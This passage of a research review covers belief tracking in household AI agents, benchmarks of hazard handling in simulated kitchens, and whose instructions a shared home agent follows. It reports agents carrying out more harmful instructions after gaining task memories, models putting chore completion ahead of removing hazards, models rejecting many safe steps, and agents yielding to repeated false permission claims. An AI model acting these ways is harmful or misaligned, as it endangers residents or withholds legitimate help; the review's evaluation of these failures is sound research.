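No one can tell the agent the true state of a real home, so Wang and colleagues also designed Estimate-Verify-Update, a procedure the agent can follow alone. The model writes down what it expects its last action to have done, compares this with the observation, and rewrites a short description of the situation, which replaces the full transcript at the next step. For example, an agent that had turned down a radiator would write that the room should be cooling, note that the thermometer still reads 24 degrees half an hour later, and record that the valve may be stuck.

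However, the estimate is not a true prediction, because the formula for this step includes the new observation in the model's inputs, which gives the model access to the outcome when it generates the estimate.

The procedure raised success rates in every comparison across three simulators, ALFWorld, VirtualHome and ScienceWorld, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that the researchers prompted without further training, gained between 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points when they added the procedure to ReAct. A gain of 0.7 points is one extra success in about 140 tasks. Small models trained to use the procedure gained between 1.5 and 31.6 points. The largest gain was for a model with 3 billion parameters, whose success rate on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

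Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the improvement. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 46.3% of ALFWorld tasks when it reflected several times before acting, and on 49.8% when it used Estimate-Verify-Update, which took slightly less text. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the procedure reduced the total text per task by about a quarter because the short description replaced a long transcript.

DeepSeek V3.2 was the only large model in these tests, so they provide little evidence of how often stronger models from 2026 show belief inertia. ALFWorld may no longer be hard enough to measure this, since Kumar and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 already solved most of its tasks without help.

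### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

A more radical remedy is to have a separate program do the estimating instead of the language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine carries out the two-step update and gives the model a list of states with their probabilities. The model then chooses the action without ever receiving the transcript. In the bedroom example, the model would receive "occupied 0.21, empty 0.79" and a fixed description of the task.

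They tested it on the Tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected result of −6.5 points. After two readings that agree, the probability that they are correct rises to 0.97 and the expected result to about +6.7.

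With the engine, OpenAI's GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average before it opened a door, and it chose correctly in 38 of 40 episodes. Without any belief, it opened a door at once every time and chose correctly in 32 of 40. It did the same when it kept a description of its belief in prose, which supports the idea that the explicit number made the difference.

The evidence is thin, though. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same configuration for 25 episodes, it succeeded in only 21 (84%), close to the 80% of the other two methods. On a second task, a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, they found no reliable difference in the scores, and the prose description had the highest average. They planned to test six comparison methods and ten variations of the engine, but the budget covered two of the methods and three of the variations.

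Neither task tested the prediction step properly. The tiger stays put while the agent listens, and the simulated network never changed, so leaving out that step made little difference. In a home, the prediction step makes the agent less certain of an hour-old reading.

The main obstacle to using the engine in a home is that someone must list the possible states in advance and supply all the probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a house produce 1,048,576 combinations, and a complete table of how each combination could lead to every other would have about 1.1 trillion entries for a single action. Approximate methods, such as tracking a sample of likely states, avoid the full table, but Chattopadhayay and Halder did not test them. Someone would also have to measure figures like the 60% and 98% in the heating example, which depend on where the sensor is and how the occupants sleep. If these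 figures are wrong, the engine's guarantees no longer hold. The engine raises an alert when it receives an observation that is impossible under its model, but a person sleeping in an armchair would not trigger one.

### Would accurate beliefs help?

Kumar and colleagues asked whether an agent would benefit from having an accurate belief, leaving aside how to build one. They wrote a belief tracker by hand for each of three text-based simulators. In ALFWorld, an agent could ask the tracker where an object was and receive a list of possible places with their probabilities. Each time the agent searched a place and didn't find the object, the tracker removed that place from the list and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

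Access to the belief helped both of the smaller models in that comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, more than a plain memory of what the agent had already seen. The researchers then changed ALFWorld so that objects turned up in some places much more often than in others. Agents that received only a list of possible places eventually did about as well as those that also received the probabilities, but took longer. Sonnet 4.6 gained little in the two simulators where it already did well, and substantially more in BabyAI, a grid world where it had more room to improve.

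Some of the belief tracker's benefit came from the game's own rules, as one success shows. Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg, heat it and put it in the bin. Without the tracker, it searched the fridge, shelves, drawers and cupboards until it ran out of steps. With the tracker, it found the egg in the bin. Kumar and colleagues had taken the tracker's list of possible starting places from the game's rules, which included the bin and ruled out several of the places the unaided agent had searched. A household agent has no such rules for where people leave their keys, so these results are closer to an upper limit on how much a tracker would help it than to a forecast.

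### Confidence in words

A less demanding approach lets the model describe its own uncertainty, so nobody has to list every possible state or measure a sensor's error rate. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into two language models. One writes a list of short claims about the surroundings and labels each as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The other chooses an action based on the goal, the latest observation and these labelled claims.

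The researchers trained both models together on one type of text adventure and tested them on three. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average success rate was 72.8%, compared with 58.3% for a model trained to choose actions directly from the transcript. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 79.3% and 74.0%. On cooking tasks, however, the 4-billion-parameter version scored lower than the direct method, at 69.0% compared with 75.5%.

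The range of labels seems to matter. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the larger model's average fell from 79.3% to 65.3%. Replacing the labelled claims with an ordinary summary lowered it to 45.3%, but that variant also omitted training for the model that writes the beliefs.

It is less clear whether the labels are accurate. Singh and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The agent's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. The paper describes this as below the chance level of 0.25, but 0.28 is above it. The scoring method may be part of the problem, because the researchers counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, which gave the worst possible score to any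 claim the agent labelled "unknown" that proved true.

Seven labels would also be too coarse for the heating decision. Switching off the heating is worthwhile only if the probability that the room is empty is above 0.962. "Almost certain" could mean a probability above or below that threshold, so the agent couldn't tell from the label whether to switch off.

The method also depends partly on deciding in advance what matters. The researchers specified the topics every belief must cover, such as the agent's location, the connections between rooms and the state of objects. An agent whose topics covered rooms and devices but not people would have nowhere to record a claim that someone is asleep. When the researchers removed the required topics and the initial training on example beliefs, the larger model's average fell to 69.3%, below the direct method. They leave it to future work for an agent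 to discover the relevant topics itself.

### Memories that outlast the facts

The errors described so far occur within a single task. Agents that keep notes between sessions can carry a wrong belief forward for weeks. A note becomes stale when the world changes after the agent writes it, and acting on the note can prevent the agent from discovering the change.

Suppose an agent gets no response from a hallway sensor because the sensor's battery is flat, and stores the conclusion that the sensor is broken. Someone replaces the battery the next day, but the agent no longer consults the sensor, so it never receives the reading that would show the sensor works. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-reinforcing error and argues that it arises because most memory systems store one conclusion and discard the alternatives, here a flat battery or a network dropout.

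Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a score, and shows the agent all of them together. When a new observation supports a conclusion with score p, the score becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

Here Δ (delta) is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old conclusion's value drops to 0.25.

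On ALFWorld, an agent with BeliefMem completed an average of 58.7% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% for no memory. With half of the stored experience, it did slightly better, at 59.9%. The other half of the memories helped in familiar rooms but cut success in unfamiliar ones from 61.2% to 53.8%. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in the memory. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a system that stored single conclusions, taking 4.75 steps on average.

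BeliefMem needs no fixed list of states, since the model can propose new conclusions as it goes. But without a fixed list, its scores are not real probabilities. They needn't add up to one, and Liao and colleagues describe them as uncalibrated confidence scores for ranking and updating, so an agent can't safely compare them with a probability threshold like 0.038.

The update rule also treats repeated evidence as independent, which was the mistake with the motion sensor. If the model rates each report of no motion at 0.7, the score for "the bedroom is empty" is 0.70 after one reading, 0.91 after two and 0.97 after three, even though the sleeper is still there and hasn't moved. A single contrary reading also cuts a score of 0.99 to 0.25, so one faulty sensor report can undo a long run of good ones.

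Age affects only how likely BeliefMem is to retrieve a note. In the ALFWorld tests, each step without an update divided a note's ranking by ten but left its score unchanged. After a month, a note that the back door is locked, with a score of 0.95, would rarely come up. But if nothing outranked it, the agent would still receive it with the same score. In the POMDP calculation, the prediction step would have lowered the 0.95 to allow for a month of people using the door.

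ALFWorld can't show how much this matters, because nobody else lives in its simulated houses and objects stay where they are until the agent moves them. A better test would include simulated residents who open windows, change batteries and go to bed while the agent is idle, and would count how often the agent acts on something that was true the day before but no longer is.

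## How safely do agents carry out household tasks in tests?

*CAPSafe*, a safety test from Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a household robot asked to microwave a plate with a slice of potato on it. The request is harmless, but there is a metal spoon in the microwave, the nearest plate is dirty and one of the potatoes has gone off. These are situational hazards, dangers that come from the state of the surroundings rather than the wording of the instruction.

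The example involves three abilities that are easy to confuse. If someone tells the robot to microwave the spoon, it should refuse. If someone asks whether it is safe to switch on the microwave with the spoon inside, it should recognise the hazard and say no. If someone asks for a warm potato, it should take out the spoon, find or wash a suitable plate, heat the food, and leave the microwave off and closed, even though nobody has mentioned safety. A robot that refused every request would pass the refusal test but never complete the task.

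### Refusing dangerous instructions

SafeAgentBench, published in 2024, tested whether household agents would refuse dangerous instructions. Farag and colleagues found that its scenes described about four objects on average and its tasks needed about three steps. The danger was usually in the request itself, so an agent could often refuse without examining the room.

The test is still useful for comparing an agent before and after a change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave agents a memory of how to complete harmless household tasks, without changing the underlying language models. At each step, the agent retrieved the three most relevant entries and read them alongside its new instruction.

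All seven models then carried out more of the harmful instructions. The rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o, from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which the memory grew as the agent worked, and compared it with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 27.9% with the memories and 23.4% with the extra instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 36.8% and 26.8%. The content of the memories therefore seems to matter.

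The researchers attribute this to such memories recording how to do things but never when to stop. A note on how to light a candle, for example, is equally useful for setting fire to a curtain. In 18% to 39% of the cases where memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had previously avoided harm because they couldn't write a working command, rather than out of caution.

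Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A household assistant that learns from its own successes could face the same trade-off, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test commercial assistants.

### Judging one action at a time

*CAPSafe* has two parts, one for recognising hazards and one for completing tasks safely, and does not test refusal. The recognition part contains 1,000 cases, half of them safe. Each case describes a room and a proposed action, and the model must decide whether the action is safe. The same action can be safe in one case and unsafe in another. For example, wiping a stove burner with a cloth is safe when the burner is cold but unsafe when it is hot. The cases cover 41 causes of fire, electrical faults, injury, poor hygiene and damage to objects.

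| Model | Accuracy (%) | Unsafe actions caught (%) | Safe actions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 97.4 | 84.0 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.2 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 87.5 | 96.4 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 78.4 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.4 | 81.4 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.3 | 63.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6 | 69.6 | 59.6 |

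Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy, 92.6%. Gemini-3-pro missed fewer than 1% of the unsafe actions, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the safe ones. If a robot needed Gemini-3-pro's approval for every step, and the model rejected safe steps at the same rate, the robot would seldom finish a 20-step task.

The models did not always do better on more serious hazards. They caught most of the hazards at the top severity level, but as a group they did worse on the level below, which includes running a microwave with a sponge inside and putting an electronic device in water.

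### Completing a whole task

The second part of *CAPSafe* has 243 household tasks of 18 types, such as making breakfast, boiling a potato and cleaning the stove burners. On average, a task takes about 22 steps in a scene with 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, of which about five can arise during the task and seven afterwards. For the microwave task, Farag and colleagues list 11 hazards. During the task, the robot must deal with a metal spoon and a metal knife in the microwave, a metal plate, a dirty plate, a dirty knife and an expired potato. Afterwards, it must make sure the cabinet, fridge and microwave are closed and the microwave, stove and tap are off.

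The model receives a full description of the scene, including what each object is made of and whether it is clean, and writes the whole plan at once. A text-based simulator then runs the plan and checks for hazards before each action. A plan passes only if it achieves the goal without causing any hazard, so one that heats the spoon and then takes it out fails even if the kitchen looks safe at the end.

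Without any safety advice, Gemini-3-pro completed 93.4% of the tasks but only 35.8% safely. The gap between this result and its 99.2% on single unsafe actions looks dramatic, but a long task also offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model catches each of 12 hazards independently, at the rate it managed on single actions. The chance of catching them all is

0.918¹² ≈ 0.36 for Qwen3-32B

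0.964¹² ≈ 0.64 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5

0.992¹² ≈ 0.91 for Gemini-3-pro

With safety advice and a chance to review their plans, these models avoided every hazard in 51%, 72% and 85% of tasks respectively. Accumulated errors could therefore explain most of the drop in that setting. Without safety advice, the models avoided every hazard in 28%, 31% and 37% of tasks. The prompt for single actions mentioned hazards but the basic planning prompt did not, which suggests that the stronger models often fail to consider safety unless someone raises it.

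This calculation is a rough guide. Hazards in the same kitchen are not independent, and a plan may avoid a dirty plate by luck. GPT-4.1 avoided every hazard in 60% of tasks with advice and review, but the same method predicts 5%.

An agent can also avoid a hazard by failing before it reaches the dangerous step, such as turning on a microwave with a spoon inside. Without safety advice, the small Qwen3-4B model avoided every hazard in 37% of tasks, the same share as Gemini-3-pro, but it completed only 30% of the tasks. The share of tasks completed safely is therefore a better measure than hazard avoidance alone.

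### Examples, guidelines and self-review

Farag and colleagues tried several ways of prompting the models to plan more safely. Every prompt included two worked examples, which in the basic version came from kitchens without hazards. The "safe examples" showed plans that dealt with hazards. The guidelines gave general advice, such as keeping food in clean places and checking that a container suits the appliance. For self-review, the model reread and revised its plan before the simulator ran it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed safely.

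| Model | No safety advice | Safe examples | Guidelines | Both | Both, plus self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 35.8 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 25.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 44.4 | 43.2 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.5 | 35.4 | 31.7 | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.0 | 39.5 | 18.5 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6 | 30.9 | 16.9 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
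| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9 | 23.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 | 19.8 | 11.9 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 10.7 |

Gemini-3-pro's best result was 78.19%, and no other model reached 65%. Safe examples helped all nine models, though Mistral-7B barely improved. Guidelines alone made a large difference only for the four proprietary models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

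Self-review raised Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score by ten points but lowered GPT-5-mini's by five. GPT-5-mini's revised plans were free of hazards more often, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 79.8% to 60.9%. Gemini-3-pro's gain amounted to five more tasks out of 243, which could easily be chance because Farag and colleagues ran each model only once.

The guidelines may also have made the models look somewhat safer than they would be in a real home. GPT-5 wrote the guidelines as a summary of the hazards in the dataset, which gave the models a hint about what they would be tested on. A homeowner can't write a similar summary of dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

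Even with self-review, the models on average took no corrective action on 57% of the hazards they encountered. Gemini-3-pro dealt with about 70%. Most of its remaining failures came from how it left the kitchen, whereas the other models more often caused a hazard while working.

### Knowing about a hazard and removing it

*CAPSafe* measures recognition and safe completion on different sets of cases. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two more directly by using the same scenes for both. In one setting, a model acts as a safety judge and describes any hazard it sees. In the other, it is partway through a chore and must choose the next action. For example, a robot about to wash a butter knife should first remove a phone from the sink.

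Researchers tested 11 models in simulated kitchens with six types of hazard. When the models received both an image and a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards as a judge of the scene but acted correctly on only 60.1% while doing a chore. The researchers ran that model on just 100 examples because of the cost. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, tested on the full set, had a wider gap, identifying 60.8% of the hazards and acting correctly on 12.3%.

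Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard but in only 19.7% of steps with one, so a general inability to plan doesn't explain its poor handling of hazards. Most of the wrong actions continued the chore. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models put finishing the task ahead of removing the danger.

Their scoring may exaggerate the gap. A model got credit for removing a hazard only if it chose one particular action and labeled its purpose as hazard removal. A robot that took the phone out but described the step as clearing the sink would get no credit. But the researchers also supplied a correct history of earlier actions at every step, so the models never had to recover from their own mistakes. That probably made the removal rates higher than they would be in a complete task.

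Agents can also remove hazards more often than they identify them. When asked about food-spoilage hazards, Gemini 1.5-ER identified only 5.6% from images alone, but it removed 93.5% during chores. A robot may fix some hazards as part of its usual routine, even if it can't identify them.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had a separate copy of each model look for hazards and pass its findings to the copy doing the chore. This raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's removal rate from 19.7% to 32.5%. The rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misuse of appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire hazards. The copies looking for hazards also often raised false alarms. Nearly all of them reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had not added one.

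### What safety prompts cost

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied hazards that appear only after a task has begun. Their test, *IS-Bench*, has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks in a physics simulator. The agent receives new images after each action, so it might not see that a plate is dirty until it opens the cupboard. The software also checks the order of events, so wiping the plate after putting an apple on it counts as unsafe, even though the plate ends up clean.

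When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% of all tasks safely. When prompted to list the risks before planning, it completed 53.8%, and the share completed safely did not change. With the same change in prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe completions rose from 42.5% to 52.5%, while its total completions fell only from 78.8% to 75.0%.

Lu and colleagues report that, on average, listing risks raised the share of safety conditions agents met by 9.3 points and lowered task completion by 9.4 points. A simple average of their published results for all 16 models gives a larger drop in task completion, about 12 points.

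In a third setting, the researchers told the agents exactly which conditions to satisfy, such as turning off the stove after use. GPT-4o then completed 67.5% of the tasks safely, twice its earlier rate. This suggests that it had mainly struggled to notice what needed attention, since it could usually act on a clear requirement.

In *SafetyALFRED*, models often identified a hazard as judges and then failed to remove it when doing the chore. This doesn't necessarily contradict the *IS-Bench* result, because the judge had been asked to look for hazards, while the model doing the chore had to notice them while pursuing another goal. The requirements in *IS-Bench* were also correct and specific, whereas the judge's warnings in *SafetyALFRED* could be vague or wrong. A homeowner who can name the danger in advance may therefore get a much safer result than one who asks the robot to "be careful".

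### Spotting danger in pictures and video

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could spot a robot's unsafe actions as they happened. Their benchmark, *HomeSafe-Bench*, contains 438 videos, some from a physics simulator and others from Veo 3.1, Google's video generator. For each video, annotators marked when the robot's movement first became visibly dangerous and when it would be too late to intervene. The best time for a warning is between those two points.

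Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 93.6% of the videos as hazardous but warned at the best time in only 14.8% of all the videos. In 66.9%, it warned before any sign of danger was visible. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.1% of the videos and warned at the best time in 13.9%. InternVL3.5-8B had the best timing of the models, with well-timed warnings in 22.1% of the videos.

The detection rates are not very informative by themselves because every video contains a hazard, so a program that always raised the alarm would score 100%. For the same reason, the test can't measure how often a model would interrupt a robot that was working safely, although the early warnings suggest this could be a serious problem.

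A different test with almost the same name, *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), puts the agent in a simulated home to search for hazards. The agent can walk, turn and look up or down, and has 20 steps to report what it finds. Its F1 score combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of hazards it finds.

The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 34.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 30.8. A person doing a sample of 50 tasks under the same rules scored 98.0. GPT-5.5 found only 14.8% of the hazards to children, such as a kitchen knife on a television stand. It spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, so it saw little of the home. All the test rooms came from one simulated home, and a different layout might change the scores.

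These models missed most of the hazards, whereas the judges in *SafetyALFRED* reported too many, probably partly because the tasks differ. A judge can raise a false alarm just by answering "yes" to a question about one scene, but an inspector has to decide where to look and then name the right object.

### Which way the results are likely to be wrong

Perfect descriptions of the scene probably make agents look safer than they would be in a real kitchen. In *CAPSafe*, the text states that the spoon is metal and the plate is dirty, so the agent doesn't have to see either. When Torres-Fonseca and colleagues removed the text descriptions and left only images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of removing hazards fell from 60.1% to 33.1%. Simulation probably also makes agents look safer, because *CAPSafe*'s robot never drops a plate or fails to grip the spoon.

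Leaving people out of the tests probably biases the results in the same direction. *CAPSafe*'s list of objects includes no people. In *IS-Bench*, only the agent changes the environment, so no child can run into the kitchen while the stove is on. Real residents might sometimes prevent an accident by turning off the stove, but they also create hazards that these tests leave out.

Other features of *CAPSafe* probably make agents look less safe than they would be in everyday use. A plan fails whether it leaves a cabinet open or runs the microwave with a spoon inside, and few kitchens have 12 hazards relevant to a single task. With self-review, Gemini-3-pro avoided every hazard in 84.8% of tasks. If hazards were independent and equally hard to avoid, reducing their number from 12 to two would raise that figure to about 97%. At that rate, a robot that did ten such tasks a day would still create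 a hazard about twice a week. These hazards might be minor, such as an open cabinet door, but the calculation leaves out dangers that are not among *CAPSafe*'s 41 causes.

The severity scores do not affect the 78.19% result, because a hazard of any severity fails a plan, but they do affect the finding about which hazards the tested models handle worst. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, set the scores. Three people from the researchers' organisation then compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority verdict matched the models' order in 28. But the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which made them easier to rank. If the scoring models underrate the same dangers that the tested models overlook, those dangers will be missing from the most serious group, and the tested models will look better on serious hazards than they are. The scores also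 ignore who is at home. *CAPSafe* rates leaving a sharp object on the floor or a seat as "moderate", the same as putting food on a dirty dish, which would be a poor guide in a home with a toddler.

These results probably make current systems look less safe than they are, because they come from older models. *IS-Bench* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *CAPSafe* used more recent models, but SMH-Bench, the test of device control, had already included successors to Gemini-3-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of model also matters, since scores in *CAPSafe* varied widely. GPT-5.5 scored low in *HomeSafeBench*, so newer models may not have solved the problem, at least when they must find hazards by sight.

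It is also unclear whether the safest model in one test would be the safest in another. In *CAPSafe*, Qwen3-32B ranked first on single actions but sixth on long tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four agent-safety tests ranked 12 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, no more than chance could produce. Those tests covered misuse, planted instructions and misaligned goals, not household hazards, and four tests are too few to rule out some agreement. Even so, a company choosing a model for a kitchen robot would need to test it with the robot's own cameras and tools rather than rely on its place in a text-based ranking.

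## Whose instructions should the agent follow?

An agent that knows the exact state of a home and avoids every hazard in it can still do the wrong thing if it follows the wrong person's instructions. Most software gives authority to whoever owns the account. This works reasonably well for an email inbox, which usually has one owner, but the devices in a home also serve partners, children, guests, tenants, carers and people with dementia, most of whom did not set up the account.

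Language models make this harder because they are usually trained as if they had only one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training examples normally put every instruction under a single "user" label. The interfaces they tested had no separate labels for different people, so the researchers had to put everyone's names and messages into one block of text. If Anna and Ben both speak to a heating agent built this way, the model receives two lines of text, and only the names show that they came from different people.

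In simplified form, Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as choosing the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a), summed over all users i, where a must be in F

Uᵢ(a) measures how well action a suits person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. F is the set of actions that the rules permit. Suppose Anna wants the bedroom at 18 degrees, Ben wants 22, and each person's discomfort grows with the square of the gap. With equal weights, the best setting is 20 degrees. If Anna's weight is three times Ben's, it is 19. But someone has to choose the weights before the agent can calculate the best action, and some choices, such as whether to lock the front door, have no middle option.

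### How models handle conflicting requests

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on requests from simulated office workers. In one example, a chief executive orders a project stopped and an engineer asks to continue it. The model could see each person's level of authority and was supposed to follow the person with the higher level. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9 out of 100 for choosing which requests to accept. For comparison, an agent that accepted two valid requests and one it should have refused would score 80.

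Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and GPT-5.2 only 57.1, so a routine model update could change whose requests an assistant accepts. Conflicting requests also reduced accuracy in carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out correctly 94.2% of the time when requests were compatible and 86.8% of the time when they conflicted.

In a second test, models had to protect confidential information from people who had no right to it, some of whom falsely claimed to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping the people who did have permission. In a home, a teenager who keeps falsely claiming a parent's permission might eventually persuade an agent like the first, while an agent like the second might also refuse the parent.

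These were synthetic offices with a clear ranking. Homes rarely have one, and when nobody has stated who takes priority, the order of the requests may matter. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave agents conflicting instructions in 1,080 scenarios. Depending on the configuration, agents followed the first instruction between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in the same message, and between 23% and 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies that picked a side mentioned the conflict or hedged. The scenarios did not involve families, but an agent that behaved the same way at home might set the bedroom to 18 degrees because Anna's instruction came first, without telling Ben why.

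### Ways to assign authority

Google Home gives the most power to an "Admin", who can control every device, add and remove people, and delete the home from the app, according to Google's help page *Manage people and permissions in the Google Home app*. The weakness of any such arrangement is that the person in charge of the account may not be the one affected by their decisions. The Admin of a tenant's thermostat could be the landlord, or an adult child who lives in another city.

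Google's roles divide this power more finely. Everyone who is not an Admin is a "Member", with basic control of devices. An Admin can also give a Member access to settings, which include the household's automations, or to activity, which includes camera and lock history. Accounts for children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, start as Members with both kinds of access switched off. But basic control is still fairly broad. Tom's Guide's *Google makes it easier to let family members use smart home devices* gives the example of a child unlocking a smart door. Google has no role for a carer, who might need to know during a shift whether the front door has opened but has no reason to look at the cameras or see anything after going home. Activity access covers all the devices, so an Admin would have to give the carer either more access than the job requires or less.

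Voice recognition lets a shared speaker apply different limits to different people. Google advises homes with more than six members to set up Voice Match, its voice-recognition feature, first for people who need specific controls, such as children and guests. But an overnight guest is unlikely to enrol, and a heavy cold or a recording could cause the system to misidentify someone. Even with perfect recognition, the household would have to decide what each person may do.

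Giving authority to whoever is in the room suits lamps and loudspeakers, since the people there have to live with the light and noise. It fails when two people in the room disagree, and it would be a bad rule for a front door, because a toddler or a burglar in the hall would have as much authority as a parent. Time limits, such as a rule that children can't turn on the television after eight, are easy to understand and check. They work badly in exceptional cases, like a fire at night or a parent who works night shifts.

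Designers can also rank these sources of authority. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) proposes a smart-home system with several agents, in which the safety agent's commands always override conflicting ones. A language model settles other conflicts, and if it fails, the system compares the agents' past performance. Giving safety priority is sensible when a smoke alarm and a heating schedule conflict, but it is less helpful when there are safety reasons on both sides. For example, locking a door may stop a confused person from walking into traffic, but it could also trap that person in a fire.

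Another approach is to have one model negotiate among the residents. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) built a prototype for homes where residents' needs conflict, such as when a child wants bright lights and a neurodivergent resident needs dim ones. They drew on a two-hour workshop with 12 people from neurodiversity, eldercare and family-support networks, and added "autonomy sliders" that let users limit how much the agent decides. Their results are hard to interpret because the abstract and introduction give different figures. The fairness score is 90% in the abstract, against 85% for a design with several agents, but 82% against 61% in the introduction. The rate of safety violations is 0% in one and 1.5% in the other. The sliders are a useful idea, but someone has to decide who may adjust them.

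### A locked front door

Suppose Ruth, who is 81 and has early dementia, asks the agent at 6:30 am to open the front door so she can go for a walk. Her carer arrives at eight and has told the agent to keep the door locked until then. Ruth's daughter, who lives elsewhere, is the Admin, and Ruth is a Member.

| What decides | Result at 6:30 |
|---|---|
| Account owner | The door stays locked if the daughter agrees with the carer |
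| Role | The door opens, if Ruth's basic access includes the lock |
| Recognised voice | The agent knows that Ruth is asking but needs another rule to decide |
| Room | The door opens, because Ruth is standing in the hall |
| Time of day | The door stays locked if the household has set a night-time rule |

The case for keeping the door locked is that Ruth could get lost, fall or be out in the cold for hours before anyone notices. She may not be able to judge that risk this morning, even if she could yesterday. She might also have agreed to the lock when she was well, and opening the door would then override a decision she made about her own future.

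The case for opening the door is that this is Ruth's home. Other adults go out in bad weather without asking anyone. Nobody would have asked the agent to lock in a healthy 81-year-old, and a diagnosis of early dementia does not show that Ruth can't decide to take a walk. Confinement is itself a harm, and it may leave her frightened or less fit. The carer also has an interest in keeping the door locked, since it makes the job easier.

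An expected-loss calculation, like the one for heating an empty bedroom, can't settle this because it would need a figure for how bad it is to be unable to leave one's own house. The result will favour the view of whoever supplies that figure, whether the carer or Ruth. The agent also has very poor evidence about whether Ruth understands the risk, since it has only her words and a few sensors.

The people involved should therefore make the decision in advance, with Ruth taking part as far as she can, and the agent should only carry it out. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that authority over shared assistants should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. For Ruth, the policy might let her go out whenever she likes while the agent turns on the porch light and messages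 the carer. If everyone agrees that she is no longer safe alone, the policy could keep the door locked at night, with a set review date and a handle that always works in a fire.

Without such a policy, a technical limit may accidentally determine whose instructions the agent follows. Google bans outside agents from unlocking doors, which makes sense as protection against burglars, but the ban would also stop Ruth from using one of these agents to open a door that someone else had locked.

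### When the account holder is the danger

Ruth's daughter and carer presumably mean well, but in an abusive relationship, the person who controls the account may use the devices against others in the home. Under Google's rules, an Admin can watch camera footage, see when locks opened and when people were at home, and remove any other member. Google can keep most of this history for up to 60 days and thermostat history for up to two years.

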